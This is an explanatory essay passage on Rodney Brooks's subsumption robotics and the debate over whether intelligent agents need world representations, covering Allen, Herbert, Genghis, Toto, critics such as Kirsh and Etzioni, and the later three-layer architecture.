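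The lowest layer steered the car away from obstacles and stopped it if something was too close in front. Because the cars were fast compared with the range of their sensors, this layer also had to brake actively. The second layer made the car wander. The third responded to moving objects by suppressing the wandering and driving towards them. The lowest layer stopped the car from reaching its target, so it followed at a small distance. This behavior came from the interaction of the first and third layers, and no part of the program specified the following or the distance.

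All three layers fitted on one programmable logic chip with 256 gates, the basic switching circuits of digital hardware. Every connection was one bit wide, and the chip could run at a few hundred cycles a second. According to the abstract of Connell's *Creature Design with the Subsumption Architecture* (1987), which Flynn and Brooks cite for its account of the control system, the constraints of the approach lead naturally to a very simple computational design. Flynn and Brooks draw a narrower lesson, that a system is easier to shrink the better its designers understand what it is doing. The team compiled the finished design onto the chip by hand, so the gate count shows how little computing the behaviour needs but not how much effort the design took.

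Tom and Jerry had abilities similar to those of Walter's tortoises, which also wandered, approached things and backed off. Brooks added a procedure for building such a machine one tested layer at a time, so that in principle more layers could always be added.

### What the design gives up

A robot built this way lacks several things that Shakey's programmers took for granted, including global data. Flynn and Brooks state that the robot never combines its sensor readings in a single map. The 1986 version allowed a machine to hold fairly elaborate data internally, and Brooks thought that the most reliable readings might feed a central representation. By 1990 he was describing an architecture with no data structures and no easy way to store anything more than simple numbers centrally. He had also come to believe that the world is its own best model, so a robot should sense it often instead of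 storing a description. His group did build a robot with a map, Toto, but the map consisted of active machines, one for each landmark, with links between neighbours.

Allen also has no central controller to compare goals and decide which is most important. The designer wired in the priorities, so Pathplan's headings replace Wander's and Avoid's commands replace Runaway's. Only the set of machines sending messages changes while the robot runs. This lets the robot choose very quickly, but it can't give one goal precedence over another in a situation its designer did not provide for.

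The design also lacks the kind of variable STRIPS used, which a program fills in by matching. The STRIPS operator for pushing a box through a door has blanks for the box, the door and the two rooms. The planner fills them by searching its list of facts for things that fit, so one operator serves for every box and every door. Allen's registers are variables in the ordinary sense, since their contents change, but its modules contain no such blanks. Feelforce responds to whatever reflects sound and cannot single out one obstacle as the box that matters.

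This saves Allen the searching and bookkeeping that Shakey had to do, and because Allen stores no facts about boxes, the frame problem never comes up. But Shakey could start planning for a new task as soon as somebody typed it in, while Allen would have needed somebody to design, wire and debug a new layer.

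## Brooks's argument against central representations, and the first replies

In 1986 Brooks still planned to add maps and reasoning at the higher levels of competence. By 1987 he no longer believed that any level should contain a central model. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) is the best-known statement of this view. Brooks finished it in 1987, four years before a journal published it, so he changed his mind very soon after Allen's first runs.

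Brooks had earlier worked on the approach he came to reject. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study of his paper, notes that he published on planning, models and symbolic reasoning in the early 1980s. In a 1997 interview, Brooks recalled how complicated his mathematics had become. He decided that an insect, which flies and navigates with about a hundred thousand neurons, couldn't be doing anything similar.

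### A conclusion and a hypothesis

Brooks made two main claims, a conclusion (C) and a hypothesis (H). He concluded from building robots that, at the level of very simple intelligence, explicit representations and models of the world get in the way, and a robot does better to use the world as its own model. He hypothesised that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction" for building the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems.

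Brooks's conclusion (C), that explicit models of the world get in the way of very simple intelligence, rests on experience with a few robots that avoid things, wander and head for places. A better robot of that kind built around a model would refute it. His hypothesis (H), that representation is the wrong unit of abstraction for building the bulk of an intelligent system, also covers most of what people do. It does not follow from C unless most human competence resembles an insect's. Both claims answer the question of whether engineers should build models into agents.

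In 1990 Brooks called symbolic AI and his own approach "somewhat complementary" and left open whether to combine them. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he rejected the combination, arguing that putting a reactive layer underneath a reasoning system only postpones the reasoning system's failures. Some colleagues assumed he was exaggerating to win people over. He replied that he believed his approach could cover all of intelligence, including human intelligence, and that experience would decide whether he was right.

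### Five supporting arguments

The argument that best connects C with H is about evolutionary time. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* dates single cells to about 3.5 billion years ago, fish to 550 million, insects to 450 million, the immediate predecessors of the great apes to 18 million and writing to less than 5,000. Brooks infers that language, problem solving and reason are fairly simple once a creature can move around in a changing world and sense it well enough to survive. Since evolution spent most of its time on moving and sensing, he argues that AI researchers should start there.

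Brooks's evolutionary argument treats elapsed time as a measure of difficulty. Jordanous recounts two objections by Oren Etzioni, who was building software agents at the University of Washington. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) appealed to the theory of punctuated equilibria, on which long periods of little change alternate with short bursts of rapid change, so a step that took little time may still have been hard. Etzioni also pointed out that, by the same reasoning, researchers should copy the bodily hardware of organisms and expect intelligence to follow. Brooks's own dates support this objection. About 84 per cent of the 3.5 billion years had passed before the first fish appeared, so most of that time went on cells and bodies. Jordanous found no reply from Brooks, who had used punctuated equilibria to describe how AI research develops.

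Brooks considered a rival reading of the dates, in which symbols were the key invention and progress was fast once evolution had them. He answered that robots based on symbols perform worse than his, but that comparison is about moving around, where symbols have the least to offer. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991), a cognitive scientist's reply in the same journal volume as Brooks's paper, makes the rival reading more plausible. Language lets people store precise knowledge and pass it on, and culture transmits it much faster than genes could. Reason could therefore have developed quickly without being simple. The evolutionary argument gives a decent reason to study insects early, but it offers little support for H.

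Brooks also argued that researchers did the intelligent part of the work themselves when they chose what a program would represent. A program of the period might describe a chair as something a person can sit on and stand on. A researcher had already looked at real chairs, decided that only these two facts mattered, and discarded the rest. In Brooks's view, this left the program with little to do except search. He added that the right selection depends on the task. A monkey trying to reach some bananas needs to know about boxes and what is above what, while a monkey deciding whether the bananas are rotten needs a quite different description.

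The criticism is fair in the case of Shakey, whose builders simplified both the statements in its model and the rooms those statements described. But Brooks made similar choices for Allen, such as deciding that an obstacle should act like a repelling force. Kirsh notes that finding easily detected cues for a robot to respond to is one of the hardest problems its designer faces. A designer can use concepts to solve this problem and then build the solution into the wiring, where the concepts are no longer visible. The argument therefore counts against models that researchers write by hand, but not against models that a machine forms for itself.

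Brooks also complained that nobody could test the interfaces between the parts of an AI system. Researchers in vision, planning and language worked separately, and each group assumed that another would eventually supply what it needed. Brooks thought human intelligence was too poorly understood for anyone to divide it up correctly. He compared his colleagues to flight researchers of the 1890s who travel forward in time, ride in a 1980s airliner, and go home and try to copy it without knowing why it flies.

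Planning researchers assumed that a vision system would deliver a complete three-dimensional description of a scene. Brooks, in *New Approaches to Robotics*, traces this assumption partly to an MIT project from the time of Shakey, in which a camera and a robot arm copied a structure of white blocks against a black background. The project encouraged people to think such a vision system was possible, even though its programs would have failed with simple curved objects or careless lighting.

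This is a strong argument for building and testing complete robots, but not obviously one against representations, because Shakey was also a complete robot, and its builders had to make its vision routines and planner work together. Jordanous adds that Brooks also has to divide intelligence into layers, and asks how a designer would know that the layers are the right ones or that none is missing. Brooks can answer that each layer runs in the real world as soon as it is finished, so a bad choice shows early. He conceded that nothing guarantees in advance that useful behaviour will emerge from the layers together, and compared this to the rules of thumb that symbolic programs use to limit their searches, which also come with no guarantee.

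Brooks's most famous sentence, "the world is its own best model", rests on the argument that models go stale. The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so the robot has to sense it "appropriately and often enough". The Cart's troubles with moving shadows are an extreme example of the problem with relying on a stored model instead. Brooks wrote that Allen performed better than the Cart on comparable tasks with much less computation, though the comparison is limited because the Cart used a camera and Allen used sonar.

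Part of this argument weakened as computers got faster, because a robot that rebuilds its model many times a second is rarely far out of date. The slogan also has limits that do not depend on speed. A robot can sense only what its sensors pick up now, so it can miss a wall that returns no echo. It also can't learn from the world what a step would do without taking it. Kirsh identifies the hidden assumption that the world is benign, so that a bad move rarely leaves the robot in a situation it can't escape. That is reasonable for a slow robot in an office, but much less so for one near a staircase.

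Brooks also kept a principle from Herbert Simon, who observed that an ant's path across a beach is complicated mainly because the beach is. Brooks complained that Simon suggested the same might be true of people and then, within two pages, returned to studying how they solve arithmetic puzzles. The ant example shows that complicated behaviour is poor evidence for a complicated controller, but not that the controller is always simple. Jordanous takes up the philosopher Andy Clark's example of a sunflower, which turns to face the sun and benefits from doing so. If useful reactions to the surroundings were enough for intelligence, the sunflower would be intelligent. Brooks avoided defining intelligence and described it informally as the sort of thing humans do "pretty much all the time", which excludes sunflowers but leaves the boundary unclear.

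### What Brooks denied and what he allowed

Brooks said in 1991 that critics were wrong to read "Intelligence without representation" as rejecting all representations, although its title suggests that.

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The world | One complete model that the whole system consults | Partial models, each limited to what one layer needs |
| Messages | Tokens with meanings attached, which rules match and combine | Numbers passed from one process to another |
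| Goals | Explicit goals from which some process selects | Goals that exist as activity in part of the network |
| The future | Plans that a reasoning system works out by manipulating symbols | Stored state, expectations and predictions inside the network |

Brooks's wording changed more than the table shows. In 1987 he argued that a number passed between two processes was not even implicitly a representation, because it involved no variables, rules or choices. By 1991 he was writing that there can be representations "which are partial models of the world". Allen's running total of distance and the landmarks in Toto's map are representations, but they don't break his rules because neither is central.

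Brooks drew support for decentralisation from neuropsychology. Rosaleen McCarthy and Elizabeth Warrington had studied a patient, TOB, who lost much of his knowledge of living things in old age. When shown a picture of a dolphin, he could talk about its habitat and how people train it, but when asked in words what a dolphin was, he thought it was either a fish or a bird. He had no such trouble with objects such as wheelbarrows. His case is good evidence against a single store of facts that every part of the mind consults, but it is no evidence against representations, because the natural explanation is that TOB had more than one store of knowledge about dolphins and could still use one of them.

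Brooks was more careful about what intelligence requires than his reputation suggests. He argued that the organisation used in traditional AI can't be necessary for intelligence, because human brains aren't organised that way. But he also thought nobody yet knew whether the brain's own organisation was necessary, and that for a while researchers could at most show that a particular approach was sufficient.

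### The observer and the physical grounding hypothesis

People watching Brooks's robots often thought the robots had internal models when they didn't. Herbert, a robot that collected empty drink cans, seemed to plan paths and build maps but did neither. Brooks concluded that intelligence is "in the eye of the observer", and that central representation and central control are too. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, working on robots at SRI at the same time, agreed that a robot need not manipulate symbols when it runs, but thought an observer could legitimately describe it as having beliefs and goals. Programmers using their system wrote in terms of goals, and a compiler turned the result into a circuit of logic gates.

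Brooks could correct the observer because he knew how he had wired Herbert. That is rarely possible with an animal. Brooks gives the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*. In 1991 biologists had a complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons but still did not understand very well how the circuits control its behaviour. So outward behaviour doesn't prove either that a central model exists or that one is missing.

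*Elephants Don't Play Chess* replaces the physical symbol system hypothesis with Brooks's physical grounding hypothesis, under which an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world. In a symbolic program, the word "box" means something to the programmer, but nothing inside the program links it to boxes. A physically grounded system gets all its knowledge from sensors and expresses all its goals as physical action. Brooks added that once his group committed to this approach, the need for traditional symbolic representations "soon fades entirely".

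These are two separate claims, and only the second supports doing without representations. The hypothesis itself is about how an intelligent system gets its representations, so a designer who liked maps could accept it. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, asks whether Brooks is proposing to ground representations or to get rid of them, and concludes that he must mean to get rid of them. Brooks's partial models suggest that he wanted to ground a few and get rid of the rest.

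### Pengi and the bee that is chasing me

Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, reached similar conclusions by a different route. They held that most everyday human activity is routine and involves little problem solving or planning. Their 1987 program Pengi plays a video game in which one character faces many opponents that can launch projectiles.

Pengi's visual system can place six markers on objects in the game, and each marker follows its object as it moves. The program stores only the markers' positions. A network of logic gates then works in three stages. The first detects aspects of the situation, such as a projectile about to hit the character from the north. The second combines these signals to suggest actions, and the third chooses among the suggestions by a fixed order of priority.

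Pengi's important idea is the deictic representation, which identifies a thing by its current relation to the agent. A traditional program might store facts about Bee-27, whereas Pengi registers the-bee-that-is-chasing-me-now. Pengi can therefore single out one object, which Allen could not do. It doesn't need the variables that STRIPS had to fill in, because whichever bee is chasing it triggers the same circuit.

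Pengi is weaker evidence against models than it may seem. Agre and Chapman gave it a list of game pieces instead of an image, so it avoided the hard part of vision. It also has operations that predict the consequences of an action such as launching a projectile. These operations amount to a world model in a narrow sense, although the program derives each prediction from the current state of the game and keeps no separate description. Pengi supports Brooks's design objection to storing names and facts about every object, but it does not refute the case for prediction.

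### Kirsh on concepts

Kirsh submitted his reply in November 1987, before Brooks had published most of his clarifications. He asks what Brooks means by "representation". The wires in Brooks's robots carry messages that covary with earlier signals, and often with things in the world such as edges or the movement of a hand. If covariation is enough for representation, Brooks already accepts representations. Kirsh therefore takes Brooks to be rejecting symbolic representations, which a system can combine and manipulate so that the meaning of a combination depends on the meanings of its parts. He thinks the important issue is whether an agent needs concepts.

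For Kirsh, having a concept means being able to find what different cases have in common and apply it to new cases, including imagined ones. An agent with the concept *red* grasps that both apples and paint can be red. An agent that can make one judgement about the number 5, such as that it is prime, can make others, such as that it comes after 4. Kirsh grants concepts to chimpanzees, allows that dogs may have elements of them, and denies them to praying mantises. Between covariation and concepts he places the intermediate results of vision, such as edges and depth maps, which carry explicit information but which an agent can't think with. He complains that Brooks's arguments apply best to concepts, but that Brooks words them as if they ruled out the intermediate results too.

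Kirsh takes the case for doing without concepts seriously. His example is a jigsaw puzzle. The player doesn't need to plan, because a correctly placed piece never spoils a later one, or to work out the full shape of every piece, because a well-trained eye picks out the corner that matters. Kirsh describes this as exchanging representation for control. A creature that knows where and when to look, and which activity to switch on, can do without much of a model. He contrasts the jigsaw with laying a tea tray, where the place of each item affects the rest and the whole arrangement has to stay stable on the walk to the parlour. Brooks had suggested that about 97 per cent of human activity is of the jigsaw kind. Kirsh doubts this and gives reasons under four headings.

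Kirsh argues that people often adjust their actions to things that are far away or haven't happened yet. Someone who hears that a friend has broken both legs will expect to see a person on crutches and will recognise the friend from a distance. A simple network can store a little about the future, but not much if the future could unfold in many ways. People can also take advice, which usually comes from somebody else's point of view. Kirsh answers the objection that concepts are too slow by pointing out that speakers choose among dozens of words within a few hundred milliseconds.

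A creature that corrects its mistakes by retracing its steps faces a perceptual problem, because it must recognise places it is now approaching from the other side. A stored picture won't match, so the creature needs a record that does not depend on viewpoint. Grasping raises a similar difficulty, because the right grip depends on an object's shape, weight, hardness and texture. A table listing a grip for every combination would be enormous, so it is easier to work out the relevant properties when they are needed. Kirsh says explicitly that these intermediate results are not concepts.

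He asks how a robot that picks up Coke cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny round surface could learn to pick up coffee cups. The two objects differ in almost every small feature the robot uses, but a system that describes them more abstractly can easily detect their similarity.

On control, he imagines a household robot making a midnight snack. A simple robot would follow what he calls the refrigerator model of desire, opening the door and choosing according to what is inside and which need is strongest. This works for hunger and thirst, but a person also weighs taste, diet and appearance, and will pass up a bad breakfast for the promise of a good lunch. The robot will also need to recover from failures. When the usual fixes don't work, a radio repairman reasons about why the set is behaving that way, but a robot without a model has only a few responses to try.

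Brooks can answer some of this. He can grant that his wires covary with the world, and even that some of them represent it, because he objected to central, manipulable representations. He can also accept intermediate results as long as one layer computes them for its own use. Toto, which could recognise landmarks and find its way between them, is a partial answer to the point about going back. Brooks also thought it unfair to dismiss an approach for what it can't do yet, just as it would be unfair to say that elephants have no intelligence worth studying because they don't play chess.

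Brooks has no comparable answer on advice and competing desires. He expected thought to emerge as robots dealt with more complex worlds, but could not point to a robot in which it had. Kirsh does not prove his case either. His abstract states that concepts are either necessary for some kinds of perception, learning and control or make them computationally simpler. The Coke can and grasping examples support the second claim, which bears on design. To support the claim that concepts are necessary, he mostly argues that it is hard to see how a system could manage without them.

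### Etzioni on software agents

Etzioni accepted Brooks's demand for complete agents in real environments, but argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, which nobody designed for the agent's convenience. His "softbots" (software robots), which act in such environments, cost little to build and test. They also spare the researcher problems that he considered difficult but peripheral, such as the mechanics of perception and movement. Building a softbot for the UNIX operating system led his group to work on planning with incomplete information and on mixing planning with execution.

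Brooks concedes part of this in his own distinction between situated and embodied systems. In *New Approaches to Robotics* he calls a system situated if it deals with the here and now of its environment, and embodied if it has a body that experiences the world directly. An industrial paint-spraying robot is embodied but not situated, because it goes through the same motions whatever object is in front of it. An airline reservation system is situated but not embodied, and the same is true of a softbot.

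Brooks can still defend the need for a body. He argued that researchers who build real robots can't fool themselves about how good their simulated sensors are. In his experience, the puzzles that seemed to require symbolic reasoning rarely came up on physical robots, while perception and action turned out to be much harder than expected. A UNIX system also gives an agent file names and directory listings, so the difficult step of turning raw signals into symbols is already done. Etzioni would reply that this is the advantage of working in UNIX. Their disagreement about which problems are central to AI concerns how to study agents more than what agents need inside them. But Etzioni's examples suggest that planning remains useful in a real, changing environment, which counts against H in its general form.

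### Later assessments

Müller asked what was distinctive about Brooks's proposal. Any robot that isn't a simulation has a body and is in the world, so embodiment and situatedness don't set Brooks's robots apart. He concluded that the rejection of representation doesn't either, and that Brooks's systems have as much or as little representation as traditional AI. This leaves the advice to start with complete agents and the refusal to give them a central controller as the distinctive parts.

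Müller's argument depends on the difference between carrying information and representing. He borrows Peter Wallis's example of a rock hanging from a tree. A sign says that a wet rock means rain and a swinging rock means wind. The rock carries information about the weather, but it represents the weather only for people who read it that way. Müller argues that the same is true of a number in Shakey's memory. The programmers regard it as a location, but it works the same way whether or not anybody does. In his view, neither Shakey nor Allen contains representations of its own.

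Müller's argument bears on the explanatory question, but it depends on a demanding standard for what counts as a representation. By the looser standard that makes the map robot's floor plan a representation, Shakey's record of a wall is one too, because the robot steers by it when the wall is out of view. Müller would say that "steers by it" is still our description of a mechanism. He leaves open whether a state can have the function of representing independently of any interpreter, but his argument works only if it can't, at least in computers. His point about architecture, that Shakey had a central description and Allen did not, doesn't depend on this.

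Jordanous wrote in 2020 that, after nearly thirty years, the behaviour-based approach showed no signs of becoming dominant in AI, although it might still lead to highly intelligent robots. She also questions Brooks's rule that researchers should start with simple robots but not with simple environments. He appealed to evolution to support this rule, but human environments became more complicated as people did, and parents simplify the world for their infants. The approach's limited popularity doesn't refute H, because a field can neglect a good idea. But H predicts that engineers will do better without representations when building the bulk of an intelligent system, and by 2020 its supporters had not shown this for anything much beyond the abilities of simple animals.

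## What the subsumption robots achieved and where they stalled

Brooks wanted experience to decide between his approach and the symbolic one, so his robots' performance matters at least as much as his arguments. After Allen and the toy cars, his group built Herbert, which handled objects; Genghis, which walked; and Toto, which found its way around a building.

### Herbert picks up a can

Jonathan Connell, a student in Brooks's group, programmed Herbert to wander through offices, find a soda can, pick it up and bring it back to where the robot had started. According to MIT's record of his final report, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, more than 40 independent behaviours ran on 24 processors. The robot had infrared sensors for following walls, a laser scanner that produced a depth image once a second, a compass, and an arm with simple sensors on the hand.

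The group restricted the program so that no behaviour could keep information for longer than three seconds or send a message to another. Each behaviour read sensors and issued commands, and a network with fixed priorities chose between conflicting commands. So the behaviour that found cans could not signal the arm when one was ready.

Connell (1988), in *A Behavior-Based Arm Controller*, describes the 15 behaviours that moved the arm and explains how they managed without such a signal. The hand always pointed straight down. Two infrared beams crossed about two inches in front of it, another ran between the fingertips, and switches closed when the fingertips touched something. One grasp went like this:

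1. The laser scanner detects something shaped like a can. A behaviour drives the wheels until the can is in front of the arm, and then stops them.
2. Another behaviour monitors the wheel encoders, which are sensors that measure how far the wheels turn. It blocks all arm commands while the robot is moving, and stops blocking them once the wheels have been still for a while.
3. ENGARDE lifts the hand out of its parked position and then stops issuing commands. DESCEND, the default behaviour, lowers the hand.
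4. If the fingertips touch a table, BOUNCE raises the hand, and SURFACE moves it forward and slightly down until they touch again. The hand hops along the table in this way.
5. When either of the crossed beams detects an object, EXTEND moves the hand forward. When the object is at the point where the beams cross, OVER raises the hand. The two together lift the hand just above the top of the can and then carry it forward, so that the can passes between the fingers.
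6. The can breaks the beam between the fingertips. GRAB closes the fingers, and STOP freezes the arm because the beam has just changed.
7. HOIST and HOME both respond to an arm that has stopped anywhere except its parked position. HOIST lifts the can and draws it back, and HOME parks the arm.
8. A behaviour that blocks wheel commands while the arm is out now lets them through, and the robot drives off.

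Connell calls this communicating through the world. The wheels affect the arm only by standing still, and the grasp leads to the retraction only because the arm stops. He had written HOME for an arm that got stuck, and found that it also brought back cans. When people put a can in Herbert's hand, the fingers closed and the arm retracted just as if the robot had found the can itself.

Herbert returned home by a similar method, following rules such as turning left after going south through a doorway. It used one set of rules when its fingers were open and another when they held something, and the position of its fingers was its only lasting record of whether it was fetching or returning. By choosing the rules carefully, Connell got the robot to retrace its route fairly reliably without a map.

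Connell wrote that the arm used partial representations spread among its behaviours. It had only seven yes-or-no facts about the hand's position, four to locate the parking position and three for the edges of the arm's working area. Even so, Herbert is a good example of how little a robot may need to store for a task that seems to require a plan.

It is less clear how well Herbert worked. In 1991 Brooks reported tens of trials in which it found cans reliably, more than 100 successful pick-ups, many hours of reliable navigation, and "one finale" in which it did the whole task. Gat calls the robot very unreliable and writes that there is no record of it ever retrieving a can flawlessly. Both accounts can be true if something went wrong during the finale, and in either case complete runs were very rare. Brooks blamed the hardware, whose chips worked loose within about 15 minutes on average.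 That may explain why he could report only one complete run, but one run is too few to show that 40 behaviours could work together dependably. Gat adds that by the late 1990s no other subsumption robot had matched Herbert's abilities.

### Genghis and the missing body model

Genghis was a one-kilogram, six-legged robot with two motors per leg. The first layer of its controller made it stand, and the second made it walk without using any sensors. Further layers used force measurements to adapt its steps to rough ground and lift its legs over obstacles, and lifted its feet in response to signals from two whiskers. The last layers used heat sensors to make Genghis walk only when a person was present and follow that person by changing how far some of its legs swung back.

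A conventional walking robot would keep a record of its body's position and orientation. A path planner would update this record, and the controller would use it to work out what each leg should do. Brooks stresses that Genghis had no such record, even for a single leg. The two motors on a leg took commands from different parts of the network, and each motor's controller passed on whatever message arrived without combining it with others. The group added every new ability without altering the existing network. Pattie Maes and Brooks later gave a six-legged robot a way to learn to coordinate its behaviours, and it learned to walk from the negative feedback it received when it fell.

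Genghis is probably the best evidence for Brooks's view that explicit models get in the way of simple abilities. He believed that the robot coped with rough ground because its control was distributed, but he offered no comparison with a centrally controlled walker on the same ground. Walking also suits the approach unusually well, because sensors on a leg can detect nearly everything that leg needs to respond to, such as the ground pushing back or a bump against the foot, as it happens.

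Following a road is similar, because the road is always in front of the camera. In the early 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a vehicle that had to drive itself along paved roads. Brooks recounts that the first programs tried to build a three-dimensional model of the road and plan a path along it, but failed because they could not recover an accurate model from the images. Teams at Martin Marietta and Carnegie Mellon then succeeded with programs that found the road in the image and steered to stay on it, without a three-dimensional model. Neither team used subsumption, so the advantage of reactive control for such tasks did not depend on Brooks's design.

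### Toto's map

Toto had to reach places that its sensors could not detect from where it stood. Maja Matarić, another member of the group, gave it a ring of twelve sonars and a compass. Its lower layers made it wander and follow walls without hitting anything, and other behaviours recognised landmarks such as walls, corridors and cluttered areas.

Toto's map was a collection of identical behaviours, initially unassigned. Each time the robot came to a new landmark, it assigned one of them to that landmark and linked it to the behaviour for the neighbouring landmark. The behaviour for the robot's current location was the most active. When a user chose a destination by pressing a button on the robot, activation spread from the destination along the links, and the robot moved according to the activation that reached its current location.

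Suppose Toto has passed a corridor, a cluttered area and a long wall, in that order, and is back in the corridor when somebody selects the wall as its destination. Activation spreads from the wall to the clutter and then to the corridor. At each place, Toto moves in the direction the activation came from, so it goes first to the clutter and then to the wall. No part of the robot ever holds the whole route. If someone carried Toto to the clutter halfway through the trip, it could continue from there once it had recognised the place.

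Matarić improved the map by adding behaviours. One predicted what the robot should come to next, which let it recover after getting lost. Another roughly estimated the robot's position by adding up compass headings over time, which helped it tell similar places apart.

Brooks argued that this map differed from the models he rejected. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, a paper from about 1990, he wrote that its features are records of certain detectors firing as the robot moved about, not objective things in the world. Though noisy, the detectors gave the same result each time the robot passed a given place, even on a slightly different path. Toto's "corridor" is therefore whatever makes the corridor detector fire, and it need not match what a person would call a corridor.

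Toto's map is a representation. The behaviour for the long wall stands for a place even when the robot is somewhere else, the robot steers by it for that reason, and it can be wrong if somebody rearranges the furniture. The behaviour also does some computing, but it still counts as a representation because that depends on how the system uses a state, not on the state's format. Toto even has a small world model, because the map's links and expectations predict which landmark will come next if the robot carries on. The map isn't a central representation, since the behaviours that avoid collisions never use it. But once Brooks's group wanted a robot to go somewhere out of sensor range, with the destination chosen at the press of a button, they had to give it stored information about places.

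### Why the robots stopped growing

By 1990 the group had shown that robots controlled in layers could grasp, walk and make maps. But the design's main promise was that builders could keep adding layers. Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone tested the design experimentally and reported in 1991 that its most important problem was a lack of modularity. Gat quotes their findings at length.

Because upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, Hartley and Pipitone could not design the layers independently, and the upper layers became more and more complicated. Even a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle could force them to redesign the whole controller. Connell had run into the same difficulty with Herbert. He noted that a finished lower layer might have to be radically restructured to provide the signals a higher one needed, which "seems to defeat the claim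 of incremental extensibility". He therefore forbade such connections and had the behaviours communicate through the world.

Hartley and Pipitone found that remedy useful in only a few cases, because very similar states of the world could call for different actions depending on the context. Herbert's arm, for example, could stop because the hand had closed on a can, because it had reached the limit of its workspace or because it was stuck. Retracting was a reasonable response to all three, so HOME did not need to distinguish between them. If Connell had wanted the arm to try again when it was stuck but retract when it held a can, some behaviour would have had to check another sensor or remember what had just happened.

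They also objected to the fixed ranking of layers, because calling one behaviour higher than another was sometimes artificial, and sometimes the lower one should take priority. Allen's halt reflex, which no upper layer could override, was one such case. A designer has to find all of these cases in advance. Gat points out that these are criticisms of a way of building robots and don't bear on whether subsumption is a good model of human intelligence.

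Brooks listed similar problems himself. In 1990 he named four that his approach had to solve soon:

- getting many behaviours, for example more than a dozen, to cooperate productively
- combining information from several senses when a task really requires it
- automating the design of the connections between behaviours
- automating the construction, or at least the modification, of individual behaviours

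Connell had a partial answer to the problem of combining senses. One of Herbert's behaviours kept the hand from hitting things in front of it, and another kept the fingers from jamming into the table. Each used its own sensors, and one had fixed priority over the other. Connell therefore didn't have to calibrate one set of sensors against the other, but this method works only if each sense alone is enough to choose a safe action.

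In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks wrote that nobody knew how well these methods would scale, and that no analytical tools existed for predicting the conflicts that might arise when a designer combined behaviours. Two years earlier, Connell had seen no apparent limit on the size of such systems. One reason for the more cautious view was Attila, which succeeded Genghis and had ten processors and more than 150 sensors. Brooks wrote that many of the issues in the paper had come up as the group tried to work out how to program it.

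### The wall that isn't there

Gat attributes the failures of both traditions to how they handle stored information. A sense-model-plan-act robot relies on information that goes out of date, while a robot that stores almost nothing depends entirely on its current sensor readings, some of which are wrong.

The rule robot described earlier, which keeps half a metre from a smooth wall on its left, can fail when its sonar gets no echo. The numbers in this example are made up. The sonar reads 0.6 metres, so the robot turns slightly towards the wall. At the new angle no echo comes back, and the next reading is 5 metres. The rule treats the robot as 4.5 metres too far away, so the robot turns left more sharply. This makes an echo even less likely, the reading stays at 5 metres, and the robot drives into the wall.

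Sensing more often, as Brooks advised, would not help this robot, because each new reading is wrong in the same way. It fails because it has discarded a correct reading from a moment earlier, unlike the Cart, which failed because its model of the room was many minutes old.

Gat's robot Alfred had the same problem with its sonars, and he solved it with a little memory. Alfred treated any reading much greater than the last known distance to the wall as invalid. With each valid reading, it recorded its heading and how far it had driven. When a reading was invalid, it turned back to the last recorded heading. If it drove more than two metres without a valid reading, it stopped. An open doorway and a lost echo produce similar sonar readings, and the same rule carried Alfred past both. If the wall had ended, Alfred would act on false information for at most two metres.

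These stored numbers are a representation, since they stand for a wall that the sonar currently doesn't detect and Alfred steers by them. They aren't strictly necessary for following a wall. Gat mentions that a robot could instead steer by the shortest reading among the side sonar and its two neighbours. Remembering is a design choice here, and it takes few resources, so the case counts against Brooks's advice to store as little as possible but doesn't prove that every robot needs a memory.

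### Controller, sequencer, deliberator

The first successful responses to subsumption kept its layers but changed how they were connected. Tooth, finished in the summer of 1989, was 30 centimetres long and had two processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for styrofoam cups and carried them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. Rocky III did a similar job outdoors a year later. In both robots, the higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of overriding their results, so the designer of a higher layer didn't need to know how the lower one worked.

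Gat, who co-wrote a paper on Tooth and Rocky III, reports that the two robots ran many dozens of trials without failing. He acknowledges that Herbert attempted much more, since it had to find its cans with a laser vision system, so the comparison doesn't show that the new connections alone made the later robots more reliable. Like Allen, both robots needed their programs rewritten before they could do a different task.

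Around 1990 at least three groups, working more or less independently, solved this problem in much the same way. Their design, known as the three-layer architecture, divides a robot's software according to what kind of information each layer may store. Connell, one of the designers, used subsumption for the middle layer of his system.

| Part | Stored information | What it does | Example from Alfred |
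|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Almost none, and only for a short time | Connects sensors to motors in fast feedback loops | Follows a wall, slows down near obstacles |
| Sequencer | Memories of what has happened | Chooses which feedback loop to run, and responds when one fails | Records the turns it has made, tries the next door |
| Deliberator | Predictions about the future | Runs slow computations such as planning | Matches the turns to a map, plans a route |

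The parts run at the same time, so the robot never waits for the planner. The controller may switch behaviours several times during a single computation by the deliberator. In some versions the deliberator produces a plan for the sequencer to carry out, while in Gat's version the sequencer queries the deliberator as needed.

Gat also required the controller to detect its own failures. He argued that no real robot's behaviours always succeed, but a designer can try to make sure the controller detects every failure, so that the sequencer can act on it. Herbert's behaviours mostly had no way to report a failure, and Allen recovered from an unreachable goal only because it happened to respond to being idle.

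Alfred tested the design at a robot contest in 1993. In one event it had to find a coffee pot in a maze and deliver it, using a map but without knowing its starting position. It followed a wall until its sequence of turns matched only one place on the map, then searched the possible locations of the pot and drove to the destination. Alfred could not detect the pot, so someone had to tell it when the pot was near, but it was the only robot to complete the event. One person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days. The planner could be a simple exhaustive search because the sequencer and controller kept its problem small, which Gat considers the main advantage of the design.

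Brooks had rejected this combination in 1991. Alfred's result is one contest win, but Gat could list at least half a dozen robots that used some version of the design. He concluded that planning is not sufficient for intelligent behaviour in a changing world, but that this does not show it is unnecessary.

### Cog, the Roomba and later robots

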